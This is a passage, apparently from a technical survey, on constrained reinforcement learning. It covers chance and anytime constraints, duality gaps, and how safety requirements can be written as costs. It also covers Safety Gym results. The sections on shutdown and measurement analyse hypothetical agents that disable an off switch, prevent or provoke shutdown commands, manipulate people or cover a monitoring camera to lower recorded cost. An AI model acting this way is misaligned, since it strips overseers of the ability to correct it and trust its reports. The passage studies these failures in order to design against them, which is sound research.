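For any fixed n, however, the agent may accept a small risk. Suppose an action earns 1 more than the alternative but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding the budget and incurring penalties totalling 200. The expected penalty is 0.2, so the agent takes the action. An agent with a finite penalty therefore satisfies something closer to a chance constraint than an almost-sure one.

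Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, calculate how large the penalty must be. In their version, a run that exceeds the limit incurs a penalty of λ times its total cost. Let U be the best expected reward without any limit and W the best under the almost-sure limit. A policy that earns W never pays the penalty, so the best penalised policy must do at least as well. It earns at most U before penalties and pays more than λd on every run that exceeds the limit. Therefore

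W ≤ U − λd · Pr(C > d), and hence Pr(C > d) ≤ (U − W)/(λd).

If U − W is 10 and d is 5, a penalty of λ = 2,000 keeps the probability of a violation at or below 0.1%. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes λ = 20,000.

A penalty of this size guarantees that the policy meets the chance constraint, but the policy may be much more cautious than necessary. Jiang and colleagues also consider a fixed penalty for each violating run. The resulting policy is optimal for a chance constraint with some probability δ, but the designer learns δ only after choosing the penalty. Designers who set a fine for collisions in advance have the same difficulty.

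Very large penalties also make training harder. In a double-pendulum balancing task, Sootla and colleagues found that raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs. Raising it to 10,000 or 100,000 increased that number again, though the differences were small. They attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary cost of a step was between 0 and 1.

They describe several of the resulting policies as safe with probability 1 because none of the test runs exceeded the budget. They tested each method on 500 runs, 100 for each of five training runs. A method that exceeded the budget in 0.5% of runs would still have about an 8% chance of passing this test. The results are encouraging, but no finite number of test runs can show that a violation has probability zero.

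### When no action is safe

The budget method assumes that some policy is guaranteed to stay within the limit. Piunovskiy notes that often no such policy exists, and suggests this is one reason almost-sure limits had received less attention than expected-cost limits. Resource problems are an exception, because the agent usually knows exactly how much an action will consume.

Sootla and colleagues give transitions with Gaussian noise as an example that satisfies their continuity conditions. But Gaussian noise that affects every part of the state can move it into any region with positive probability. If the cost in some region is high enough to exceed the budget, every policy has a positive probability of breaking the limit and therefore a value of minus infinity. A designer could truncate the tails of the noise in the model, but the guarantee would then depend on the chosen cutoff.

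Even when a safe policy exists, an agent can reach a state from which it can no longer stay within its budget. A car with fuel for 10 kilometres that is 12 kilometres from the nearest station hasn't exceeded its budget yet, but it will. An agent that checks only whether its next action fits the budget can drive into this situation. McMahan and Zhu show that this can't happen if every state has an action that is certain to use none of the budget. Otherwise the agent has to plan backwards from the states where the budget runs out.

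Castellano and colleagues do this with a minimal budget k(s, a), the smallest number of units of damage that the agent must be able to afford before taking action a in state s. It satisfies

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [ damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ],

where damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 if it can't. The agent may take an action only if its remaining budget is at least k(s, a). Starting with k = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly gives the right values.

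The formula uses the worst possible next state, so the transition probabilities matter only in whether they are zero. This makes k comparatively easy to learn. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, an agent that tries each state-action pair

(1/μ) ln(2S²A/ε)

times will see all of them with probability at least 1 − ε. With 100 states, ten actions and μ = ε = 0.01, that is about 1,700 tries per pair. If the rarest transition has a probability of one in a million, it is about 17 million. The calculation also assumes a simulator that can start from any state and try any action, including dangerous ones. An almost-sure limit treats a one-in-a-million accident like a frequent one, and an agent that has never seen such an accident can't allow for it.

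### Duality for chance constraints

Where an almost-sure limit is impossible, a chance constraint may be the strictest realistic option, but it can create a duality gap if the policy depends only on the current state. Suppose the agent in the two-action problem chooses twice per run, and at most half of the runs may contain a risky action. If it takes the risky action with probability p each time, a run contains none with probability (1 − p)². This must be at least 1/2, so p is at most 0.29 and the expected reward at most 0.59. Using different probabilities for the two choices doesn't help.

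The Lagrangian is 2p + λ((1 − p)² − 1/2). It's convex in p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1, where it equals λ/2 and 2 − λ/2 respectively. The larger of these is smallest at λ = 2, where both equal 1. The duality gap is therefore about 0.41.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper bound on such gaps when the agent must stay inside a set of safe states for all N steps of a run with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability of ever leaving the set is at least the expected share of steps outside it and at most the expected number of such steps. The best reward under the chance constraint therefore lies between the best rewards of two expected-cost problems, one limiting the expected share of unsafe steps to δ/N and the other limiting it to δ.

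Both of these problems have a zero duality gap if the class of policies is rich enough, as Paternain and colleagues had shown for expected-cost limits. Loosening the limit from δ/N to δ raises the best reward by at most λ(δ − δ/N), where λ is the optimal multiplier for the stricter problem. The gap for the chance constraint is therefore at most

λδ(N − 1)/N.

In the example, with N = 2, δ = 1/2 and λ = 2, the bound is 1/2 and the true gap is 0.41. The bound falls as δ gets smaller, unless λ rises enough to compensate.

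The stricter problem is also useful by itself, because any policy that meets its limit meets the chance constraint. But its limit can be far too strict. If an agent that leaves the safe set always stays outside for 50 steps, the expected-cost limit allows it to leave with probability only δ/50.

The gap disappears if the agent remembers whether it has already violated the constraint. We can assign a cost of 1 to the first violation in a run and no cost to later ones. The expected cost is then the probability of a violation, so the chance constraint becomes an ordinary expected-cost limit and the usual duality theorem applies. In the example, the agent takes the risky action with probability 1/2 the first time and then repeats its first choice. It earns 1, which equals the dual value. This policy also shows a drawback of chance constraints. Once an agent has violated the limit, it has no reason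 to avoid doing so again.

CVaR limits can be handled in a similar way, using the formula

CVaR = min over ν of [ ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/α ].

For a fixed threshold ν, this limits the expected value of a function of C, so an agent that tracks its accumulated cost again faces an expected-cost problem. The designer still has to search for the best ν.

In continuous time, *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) proves that the duality gap is zero under assumptions that include a version of Slater's condition. With the optimal Lagrange multiplier, the penalized problem has a unique optimal policy, which also solves the constrained problem. This avoids the ties between policies that cause problems in finite CMDPs. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) contrasts this approach with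 a 2015 method that replaced the probability of any violation with the sum of the violation probabilities at each step. That simplification left a duality gap and produced suboptimal policies.

### Limits at every moment

For anytime constraints, McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy that ignores past costs can be arbitrarily bad, even with one state, two actions and two steps. For example, suppose the budget is 1 and the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. On the second step, the agent can earn a reward R at a cost of 1 or do nothing. An agent that ignores the first cost must always do nothing to be sure of staying within budget, while an agent that tracks it can take the reward when the first step cost 0 and earn R/2 on average, where R can be as large as we like.

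An agent that tracks its costs does not need to randomise. If a policy randomises and never exceeds the budget, every action it takes with positive probability must be safe. The agent can therefore always take the best of these actions without losing reward or breaking the limit.

Under an anytime limit, the best reward can jump when the limit changes slightly. If the two-action problem had an anytime limit of 1, the agent could always take the risky action and earn 1. With an anytime limit of 0.999 it would earn nothing, while with an expected-cost limit of 0.999 it could still earn 0.999. The best reward is therefore not a concave function of the anytime limit, so the usual proof of strong duality fails.

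Finding an optimal policy is also NP-hard. The proof encodes the knapsack problem as a decision process with one step per item. At each step the agent either packs the item, receiving its value as reward and its weight as cost, or leaves it out. An anytime limit ensures that the packed items fit in the knapsack. With two or more limits, even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard.

Rounding makes the problem manageable, as in McMahan's later work on deterministic policies. The agent rounds each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, where H is the number of steps, so many running totals are equal. By planning with these rounded costs, it earns at least as much as the best policy for the true budget and exceeds that budget by at most ε. The running time is polynomial if the number of limits is fixed and the largest cost isn't too big. On random knapsack problems, the exact method took about a minute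 for 15 steps, while the rounded method handled 100 steps in about two seconds and overspent by at most 10%.

Lowering the budget by ε beforehand again prevents the overspend, but here the jumps can make the loss of reward large. In McMahan and Zhu's experiments with up to 50 steps, the loss was small even in the worst of ten trials, but those problems had many small items that could fill the remaining space.

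### Expected cost during learning

Guarantees about safety during learning often involve two different probabilities. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) study an agent that learns how its environment behaves while acting in it. They sample many possible models of the environment and choose policies that satisfy a tightened cost limit in all of them. With high probability, at least one sampled model is close to the true environment, in which case every policy the agent tries has a true expected cost within the original limit.

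The high probability refers to the learning process as a whole, while the expected cost is an average over starting states and random disturbances within an episode. Suppose a learning agent faced the damage problem of Castellano and colleagues and went left with probability 5/6 at every step of every episode. Its expected damage would be 5 in every episode, so it would satisfy this kind of guarantee with certainty. Yet the actual damage would exceed 5 in about 33 of 100 episodes.

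Lowering the limit on expected cost allows fewer collisions but does not rule them out. If the cost is the number of collisions and its expected value is at most 0.001 per episode, Markov's inequality implies that the probability of a collision in an episode is at most 0.001. Over 10,000 episodes, an average of ten could still have collisions.

Even the expected-cost guarantee requires prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues assume that the error of their initial model has a known bound, and that at least one policy stays within the cost limit by some margin under every model within that bound. According to Wachi and colleagues, methods that guarantee safety during training typically limit the cost of each step, while methods that limit total cost usually guarantee safety only after they converge. McMahan and Zhu leave open how an agent could learn to satisfy an anytime constraint without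 violating it during training.

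## Which safety requirements can be written as constraints

The theorems so far take the cost function and the limit as given. A designer usually starts with a requirement in words, such as "stay within the budget" or "don't interfere with the off switch", and has to find a cost function that expresses it. A requirement fits an expected-cost constraint if it bounds the expected sum of costs c(s, a) over the states and actions of a run, and if someone can measure those costs. The state may include a record of earlier events.

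We can quickly check the condition on sums by choosing between two policies at random. If both policies meet an expected-cost limit, an agent that tosses a coin before each run to choose between them also meets it, because its expected cost is the average of theirs. If a requirement holds for both policies but not for this agent, it can't be written as an expected-cost constraint, however much memory we add to the state. A limit on variance fails this check. In the two-action problem, always taking the risky action and never taking it both give a cost with zero variance, but tossing a coin between them gives a variance of 1/4.

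The table applies both conditions to eight requirements.

| Requirement | Is it a limit on a sum of costs? | Can the designer measure the costs? |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely enter a listed irreversible state | Yes | Yes, but rare events take many runs |
| Stay within a resource budget | Yes | Yes |
| Always be able to return to the start | Only for one known environment | Only by knowing which transitions are possible |
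| Limit side effects | Yes | Only by estimating what the agent could still achieve |
| Obey shutdown commands that occur | Yes | Yes |
| Don't influence whether a command occurs | Not in general | No |
| Be honest | Yes, if the state includes beliefs | Only by reading the agent's beliefs |
| Put one goal strictly before another | Yes, with the limit at its lowest possible value | As well as the underlying cost |

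### Irreversible states and budgets

Suppose a designer lists the states that count as irreversible, such as a wiped database, and wants the probability of ever entering one to be at most δ. This chance constraint can be written as a limit on expected total cost if the agent remembers whether it has already entered such a state. The total cost must be undiscounted, because discounting would give late accidents very little weight. If the reward is discounted, the problem then has two discount factors, and a stationary policy may no longer be optimal.

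Accidents are easy to observe, but a small accident probability is hard to verify. After n independent test runs without an accident, a designer can be 95% confident only that the chance of an accident per run is below about 3/n. Checking a limit of one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without an accident.

A resource budget is the easiest requirement to write as a constraint, because the designer can measure energy, money or computing time as the agent uses it. If the budget must hold on every run, the designer adds the remaining amount to the state.

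### Being able to return

A designer may want the agent to always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate call such tasks "modal", meaning that they depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does.

Suppose an agent must always be able to return to the hall where it starts, and a door leads from the hall into a room. In one building the door opens from both sides, and in another it locks behind the agent. If the agent enters the room and stays there, its states and actions are the same in both buildings, but it breaks the requirement only in the building with the lock. Any cost function gives identical histories the same total, so no choice of costs and limit is right for both buildings. Memory doesn't help, because the agent would remember the same things in both.

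Skalse and Abate define a modal reward as a function of the state, the action and the transition probabilities. They prove that for any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies as the modal reward does. They also prove that no ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the modal reward is "vacuous", but this is true by definition, because "vacuous" means that one ordinary reward works in every environment. Examples like the two buildings are more informative, because they show that a natural requirement is not vacuous.

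If the environment is known and has finitely many states, a program can search backwards from the start state to find every state from which the agent cannot return to it. The requirement can then be written as a cost of 1 for entering any of those states. Skalse and Abate object that this needs detailed knowledge of the environment, while reinforcement learning is meant for pursuing tasks in unknown environments. An agent can learn which transitions are possible, but to meet the requirement while learning, it would have to find out that a door locks behind it without going through the door.

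A designer might want a modal requirement because an agent trained to avoid unsafe states in an imperfect simulator may underestimate some risks. Requiring the agent to avoid any state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves a margin for such errors.

### Side effects

A robot that fetches a box may break a vase on the way because nobody thought to mention vases. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) is an early paper on a method that penalises such side effects without a list of them. The designer chooses several auxiliary rewards, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write it as

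penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)|,

where a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing, and Q_i(s, a) is the highest expected discounted total of auxiliary reward i that the agent can get if it starts with action a in state s. The method divides the penalty by a scaling factor, for example the sum of the Q_i(s, a₀), and subtracts a fixed multiple of the result from the main reward.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and one auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step that ends with the vase whole, while another gives 1 for every step that ends with it broken. If the agent does nothing for a step, it can still get a discounted total of 10 from the first reward by leaving the vase alone, or 9 from the second by breaking it on the next step. If it breaks the vase now, these totals become 0 and 10. The penalty is 10 + 1 = 11, or about 0.58 after dividing by 19. Walking round the vase gives the same totals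 as doing nothing, so it has no penalty.

The auxiliary rewards don't have to be designed with the vase in mind. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that in simple environments, agents avoided side effects even when the auxiliary rewards were drawn uniformly at random.

Since the penalty depends only on the state and action, it can serve as a cost with a limit on its expected total. This would address one weakness that Overman and Bayati identify in the original method, which offers no principled way to choose the penalty's weight for a desired level of safety. But the designer would have to choose an acceptable amount of impact in units with no everyday meaning. A limit on the average also allows occasional damage. With a limit of 0.058, the robot may break the vase in one run in ten.

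Measuring the Q_i is the harder problem, because each one is the solution of a separate MDP and, like the ability to return, depends on what the agent could do in its environment. If the agent's model of the environment doesn't represent the vase as fragile, the agent will calculate no penalty for knocking it over.

### Obeying a shutdown command

A corrigible agent is one that accepts correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates five criteria from a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. The agent must shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, not try to get the button pressed, create only agents that also respect shutdown commands, and otherwise pursue its task.

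The requirement to shut down when asked can be written as a constraint. The cost is 1 for each step on which the agent keeps running after a shutdown command, and a log can record these steps. But this constraint can encourage the agent to break the other criteria. Suppose the agent earns 1 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down, and a person will press a shutdown button with probability 1/2. The agent can disable the button beforehand, which reduces its reward by 0.1. If it must never disobey a command, it earns 1/2 on average by leaving the button alone and 0.9 by disabling it. The constraint therefore makes disabling the button the best policy, whereas an unconstrained agent would leave the button alone and ignore the command.

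*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes the same effect in a grid world. An agent forbidden to refuse shutdown requests makes a detour to disable the shutdown button, and one rewarded for accepting requests goes out of its way to trigger them. In a simple case, the designer can add a cost for disabling the button. Hudson points out that this doesn't work when requests can be prevented in more ways than the designer can list.

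### Not influencing the command

Requiring the probability of a press to be exactly 1/2, with an upper and a lower limit, would not stop the agent from influencing whether the button is pressed. Suppose the person wants to press the button only when the agent is malfunctioning, which happens in half of all runs. An agent that prevents the press in those runs and provokes one in all the others meets both limits. Fixing the probability is also the wrong aim, because an agent that behaves well should give people less reason to press the button.

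In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the requirement is that the agent should never block a shutdown that the person wants and never cause one that the person doesn't want. Both parts could be written as ordinary constraints if a sensor could record what the person wanted, but no sensor can.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, distinguish two kinds of obedience. An agent is obedient "on distribution" if it never carries on after a command that actually occurs. This is a limit of zero on expected cost, and an agent that prevents all commands meets it. Full obedience requires that the agent would shut down if someone gave the command, including in situations where nobody does. They write this as

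Pr(shutdown | do(command)) = 1,

where "do" means that we set the command from outside and leave the rest of the model unchanged. A designer could turn this into an ordinary cost by issuing commands at random during training, whatever the agent does. An agent that has cut the wire to its off switch then fails the test. The result may not carry over to deployment if the agent can recognise the tests.

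Even a fully obedient agent might talk people out of giving the shutdown command. Carey and Everitt therefore add two conditions. The person must be vigilant, meaning that they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be worse off if the agent kept running. The agent must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down leaves the person with an expected utility of at least zero. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that if the agent is obedient and cautious and the person is vigilant, the person's expected utility is at least zero. But vigilance and caution depend on the person's utility, which nobody can measure directly. The conditions also allow some manipulation, as in Carey and Everitt's example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

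Nayebi's definition of corrigibility over many steps has four parts:

- C1: if the agent or the person chooses shutdown, the agent shuts down permanently.
- C2: the agent never disables, hides or presses the switch, and never takes an action that raises the expected loss of human control above what doing nothing would give.
- C3: every agent it creates satisfies C1 to C3 as well.
- C4: subject to these conditions, it maximises its task utility.

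C1 and the part of C2 about the switch can be written as costs on states and actions. So can loss of control, which Nayebi represents as a meter between 0 and 1 that each action raises by an amount the designer sets. The hard part is choosing those amounts. C3 is much harder to check because it covers everything a new agent will ever do. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether a violation will ever happen, and proposes making new agents inherit the same values and checking arbitrary agents only over a limited number of steps.

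Nayebi ranks five utilities to produce corrigible behaviour. From highest to lowest, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible impact and doing the task. Nayebi calls the ranking lexicographic, but the agent maximises a single weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that the task can't outweigh the safety terms. This seems to conflict with the paper's theorem that no single reward can satisfy all five of Soares's criteria, but the theorem assumes that catastrophic states have positive rewards and that tampering with the reward yields more than twice any genuine reward. It doesn't rule out a reward that penalises catastrophes and tampering.

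Hudson also changes the objective instead of adding a constraint. The agent can refuse shutdown without penalty. Its score for an action is the reward it would expect under the original goal if it refused, plus a small bonus if it actually accepts. In the button example, leaving the button alone scores 1 and disabling it scores 0.9, and accepting adds the same bonus to either, so the agent leaves the button alone and accepts the command. It maximises only the score of its current action, so it has no reason to survive to collect later scores. The method needs accurate predictions about refusals that never happen, and it gives the agent no reason to avoid interference that doesn't lower its score.

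Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether agents would resist shutdown. In the button example, carrying on is worth 1 whether or not anyone asks the agent to stop. But to an agent that cares about human preferences, a request to stop is evidence that carrying on would do harm. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something it has found but drops it when told to. This is a fair criticism of models with a fixed reward. However, a shutdown command matters most when the agent's goals or beliefs are wrong, and such an agent may not treat the request as evidence. Thorstad replies that even if full alignment is difficult, it doesn't follow that an agent would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, and that this claim needs a separate argument.

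### Honesty

Nayebi's truthfulness utility is 1 if everything the agent says is true of the actual state and its own observations, and −1 otherwise. This measures accuracy rather than honesty. Suppose an agent inspects a bridge, finds no cracks and reports that the bridge is sound, but there is a hidden crack. The report is honest but scores −1. If the agent believed the bridge was sound but reported a crack to sell a repair, it would score 1 by luck. An agent that says nothing also scores 1, because it has said nothing false.

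A cost for dishonesty has to compare what the agent says with what it believes. For example, it could be 1 whenever the agent asserts something to which it assigns a probability below 1/2. The total cost is a sum over states and actions if the state includes the agent's beliefs. If the agent reasons by Bayes' rule from a known model, the designer can calculate its beliefs from the history, so it is enough for the state to include the history. A trained neural network may not reason this way, so the designer would have to infer its beliefs from its behaviour or internal workings, and errors in that inference can make the cost wrong.

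### Strict priority and thresholds on risk

A designer may want to put safety first and use reward only to choose between equally safe policies. This is a constrained problem in which the cost limit d is the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves. The designer has to solve an ordinary MDP to find d, and Slater's condition fails because no policy has an expected cost below d.

In a finite problem, a large enough penalty weight also makes the right policy optimal, because there are finitely many stationary deterministic policies and so a positive gap in cost between the safest and the next safest. The weight may have to be huge. For example, if the next safest policy earns 10 more and its accident probability is one in a million higher, the weight on accidents must exceed ten million.

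Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive strict priority from an axiom called Safety First, which states that any lottery with a positive chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every lottery without one. They represent such preferences with two rewards in order of priority, and show that the optimal policies keep many convenient properties of ordinary MDPs that constrained problems lack. The disadvantage is that when every action carries some risk, the agent gives up any amount of reward for the slightest reduction in risk, and reward matters only when two risks are exactly equal.

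Frank Jackson and Michael Smith discuss the corresponding difficulty for moral rules in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). A rule against killing innocent people is clear when we know who is innocent. When we don't, forbidding every act that might kill an innocent person would forbid far too much. The natural alternative is to forbid an act only if the chance of killing an innocent person exceeds a threshold. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier, who may or may not intend the deaths. If the chance that the skier is innocent is just below the threshold, the rule permits shooting. With two such skiers on different slopes, the rule permits shooting each one but forbids shooting both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is above the threshold.

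Risk also accumulates when an agent has a separate risk threshold for each action. If it takes 100 independent actions that each have a 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A limit on the whole run avoids this inconsistency. To keep the total chance of harm at 1%, the 100 actions can average only about a 0.01% chance each. But whether the agent may take a particular risk then depends on unrelated risks elsewhere in the run. This dependence makes sense for a limit on fuel but is strange for a rule against killing. The designer also has to decide what counts as a run. If a company operates 1,000 copies of an agent and each uses up its own 1% limit, about ten of them will cause harm.

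### Whether one reward can express every goal

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári argues in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* that constrained problems count against it, because they may need a randomised policy, and no fixed weighting of reward and cost makes such a policy the only optimal one. He concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for anyone whose problem has constraints, but still recommends understanding single-reward problems first.

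Training rarely finds the best policy, so Skalse and Abate study how an objective ranks all policies. They prove that a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if that ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. In the two-action problem, the constraint produces a ranking that no single reward can reproduce. Policies get better as p rises to 1/2, but every policy with p above 1/2 is worse than p = 0. With a single reward, the expected total is linear in p, so it can't rise and then fall. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the expressive power of 17 ways to state objectives.

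Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what the hypothesis assumes. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories. A single reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can represent the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

- Completeness: the preference compares any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
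- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same event to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that event.

A constrained objective can violate Independence. Bowling and colleagues use an example with four histories, but the two-action problem is enough. The safe action is better than the risky one because the risky one breaks the limit. Mixing each equally with the safe action leaves the safe action unchanged but turns the risky action into the coin toss. The preference then reverses, because the coin toss meets the limit and earns 1/2, while the safe action earns 0.

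Continuity fails too. The coin toss is better than taking the risky action with probability 0.2, which is better than always taking it. But any mixture of the coin toss with more of the risky action breaks the limit, so no mixture is exactly as good as the policy with p = 0.2. (Bowling and colleagues' printed example for Continuity contains a slip. The history they call infeasible meets the constraint according to their own table, but another of the four histories works in its place.)

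Szepesvári takes constrained problems as evidence against the hypothesis, whereas Bowling and colleagues place them outside its conditions. As in Haviv's example, which view is more convincing depends on what the limit is for. Violating Independence is reasonable if the limit caps a shared total, but much less so if it protects the people affected by a particular run, because harm to them is no more acceptable when other runs go well. An almost-sure limit fits the second case better. If the designer treats every chance of exceeding it as Safety First treats the unsafe outcome, the limit violates only Continuity.

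A common reply is that a single reward is enough if the state holds more information. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe how this works when the goal is to maximise one total while another reaches a threshold. Something outside the agent keeps the running totals, and the agent receives no feedback until the end of the episode, when the final totals determine its reward. The threshold then applies to each episode rather than to the average over episodes, which is a different requirement.

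Adding the agent's history to the state doesn't let a reward express a limit on an average. In the two-action problem, even a reward that depends on the whole history has an expected value that is linear in p, so p = 1/2 is never the only optimum. A larger state can help with other requirements. Bowling and colleagues use one to repair violations of Temporal γ-indifference, such as when the right action in one state depends on what the agent did in another. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a similar distinction for animals. The state can include changes in the importance of hunger or thirst, but no single reward can represent gathering food while keeping expected risk within a survival budget.

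With a larger state, a reward can still make the right behaviour optimal if the designer already knows what that behaviour is. In the version of the two-action problem where the agent observes a random number u, the reward could be 1 for the risky action when u is below 1/2 and for the safe action otherwise. More generally, Skalse and Abate note that every stationary deterministic policy is optimal for some reward. This supports a weak form of the reward hypothesis, but it doesn't help a designer who states a constraint because they don't know the right policy.

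### A limit is not a motive

Even when a constraint expresses a requirement exactly, the agent has no reason to do better than the limit. Let π* be an optimal policy and λ* the right price. The earlier argument about ties showed that V_r(π*) and L(π*, λ*) are equal, so

λ*(V_c(π*) − d) = 0.

If λ* is positive, the expected cost equals d, so the agent incurs as much expected cost as the limit allows whenever a looser limit would let it get more reward.

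Suppose a delivery robot may cause at most one spill per hundred trips on average, and careful driving would prevent all spills but add a few seconds to each trip. If faster trips earn more reward, a robot following an optimal policy drives just carelessly enough to spill once per hundred trips on average, whereas a person who disliked spills would accept the delay to prevent them.

A designer who wants the agent to reduce harm even when it is already under the limit can keep the limit and also subtract a penalty of w from the reward for each unit of cost. The agent then stays below the limit if further cost would earn less than w in reward per unit. In the two-action problem, each unit of cost earns a reward of 1, so a penalty below 1 changes nothing and a penalty above 1 makes the agent always choose the safe action. The designer must again choose a weight, but a mistake matters less because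 the limit still holds.

The agent also has no incentive to keep the measurement accurate. If a camera counts the spills, covering the camera lowers the recorded cost as effectively as driving carefully, and may take less time. The designer can add a cost for covering the camera, but as with the shutdown button, this works only for the kinds of interference the designer anticipated.

Carey and Everitt point out that Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility is partly about intentions, since it forbids attempts to deceive or manipulate. Carey and Everitt's own definition covers only behaviour and its consequences, which makes it easier to test without looking inside the agent. But a behavioural test can't distinguish a robot that avoids spills as a goal in itself from one that has had no profitable reason to cause them, and only the second will start to spill if faster deliveries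 later become more valuable.

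## What happens with neural networks in simulated control

Researchers often train neural networks with the basic primal-dual method, although the convergence proofs don't cover neural networks. They judge the results by experiment, usually on simulated robots.

### The standard test

Ray and colleagues designed Safety Gym so that reward and safety conflict. A robot earns reward for reaching a series of goals, pressing the right buttons or pushing a box to a target. The floor contains hazards, such as forbidden areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving obstacles. Each step with unsafe contact incurs a cost of 1. The three robots are Point, which turns and drives; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Combining the three robots, three tasks and two hazard densities gives 18 constrained environments. The layout changes at random before every episode.

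An episode lasts 1,000 steps. In the original experiments, its expected total undiscounted cost had to be at most 25, so a robot could spend 2.5% of its time in unsafe contact and still meet the limit.

Ray and colleagues compared several algorithms, with three runs in each environment, and scaled the results so that an unconstrained method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), scored 1. On this scale, PPO with a learned multiplier exceeded the limit by only 0.026, but its return was 0.24. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which calculates a new penalty at each update, had a return of 0.78 but exceeded the limit by 0.59. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors.

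With Doggo, PPO with a multiplier had a return of 0.0. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk with a network of the same size, so the network was large enough to control the legs. A simple mixture policy would probably have had a higher return. Suppose the unconstrained policy has a cost of 100 per episode and standing still has a cost of zero. Using the unconstrained policy in a quarter of episodes and standing still in the rest gives an expected cost of 25 and a return of 0.25. Few designers would want this mixture, since a quarter of the episodes have four times the permitted cost, but it meets the stated limit, so the trained policy was probably far from the constrained optimum.

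Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the suite after developers stopped supporting one of its software components. They added robots, camera input, tasks for several agents and tasks in which a robot must run fast without breaking a speed limit. Scores from different papers aren't always comparable, even on the same task. For example, *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) follows two earlier papers in making the simulator's time step 2.5 times longer to speed up learning.

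### Adding a multiplier to PPO

PPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy and then takes several gradient steps on it. Its objective gives no credit for changing an action's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, which helps keep the new policy close to the one that produced the data.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add the constraint in three steps. A second value estimate predicts future cost, just as the first predicts future reward. From these, the algorithm calculates advantages A_r for reward and A_c for cost, and the policy update uses

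(A_r − λA_c)/(1 + λ).

Dividing by 1 + λ prevents a large multiplier from causing huge policy steps. The algorithm then uses the batch to estimate the average cost of an episode, and updates the multiplier with that estimate.

### The multiplier as a controller

Stooke and colleagues point out that the usual multiplier update is what engineers call integral control. The multiplier is proportional to the sum of past violations, so it stays high for some time after the violations end. In their runs the multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, as it does in the two-action problem.

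Their remedy is a standard PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

Here Δ is the current excess cost, I is the running sum of excesses (kept at or above zero), and D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strengths of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. The proportional term reacts to a violation immediately, and the derivative term reacts to rising cost even when the cost is still within the limit.

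In the two-action problem, the basic method's distance from the solution grows by 37% per turn with step sizes of 0.1. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.5 makes the distance shrink by 73% per turn. The solution stays the same because the proportional term is zero when cost equals the limit.

For gradient steps on a binding limit, the proportional term is equivalent to the quadratic penalty in the augmented Lagrangian, which weights cost by λ + ρ(V_c(π) − d). The penalty creates an additional curvature term. Stooke and colleagues' equations contain the same term because their multiplier includes the proportional part, although they argue that their method avoids the curvature term.

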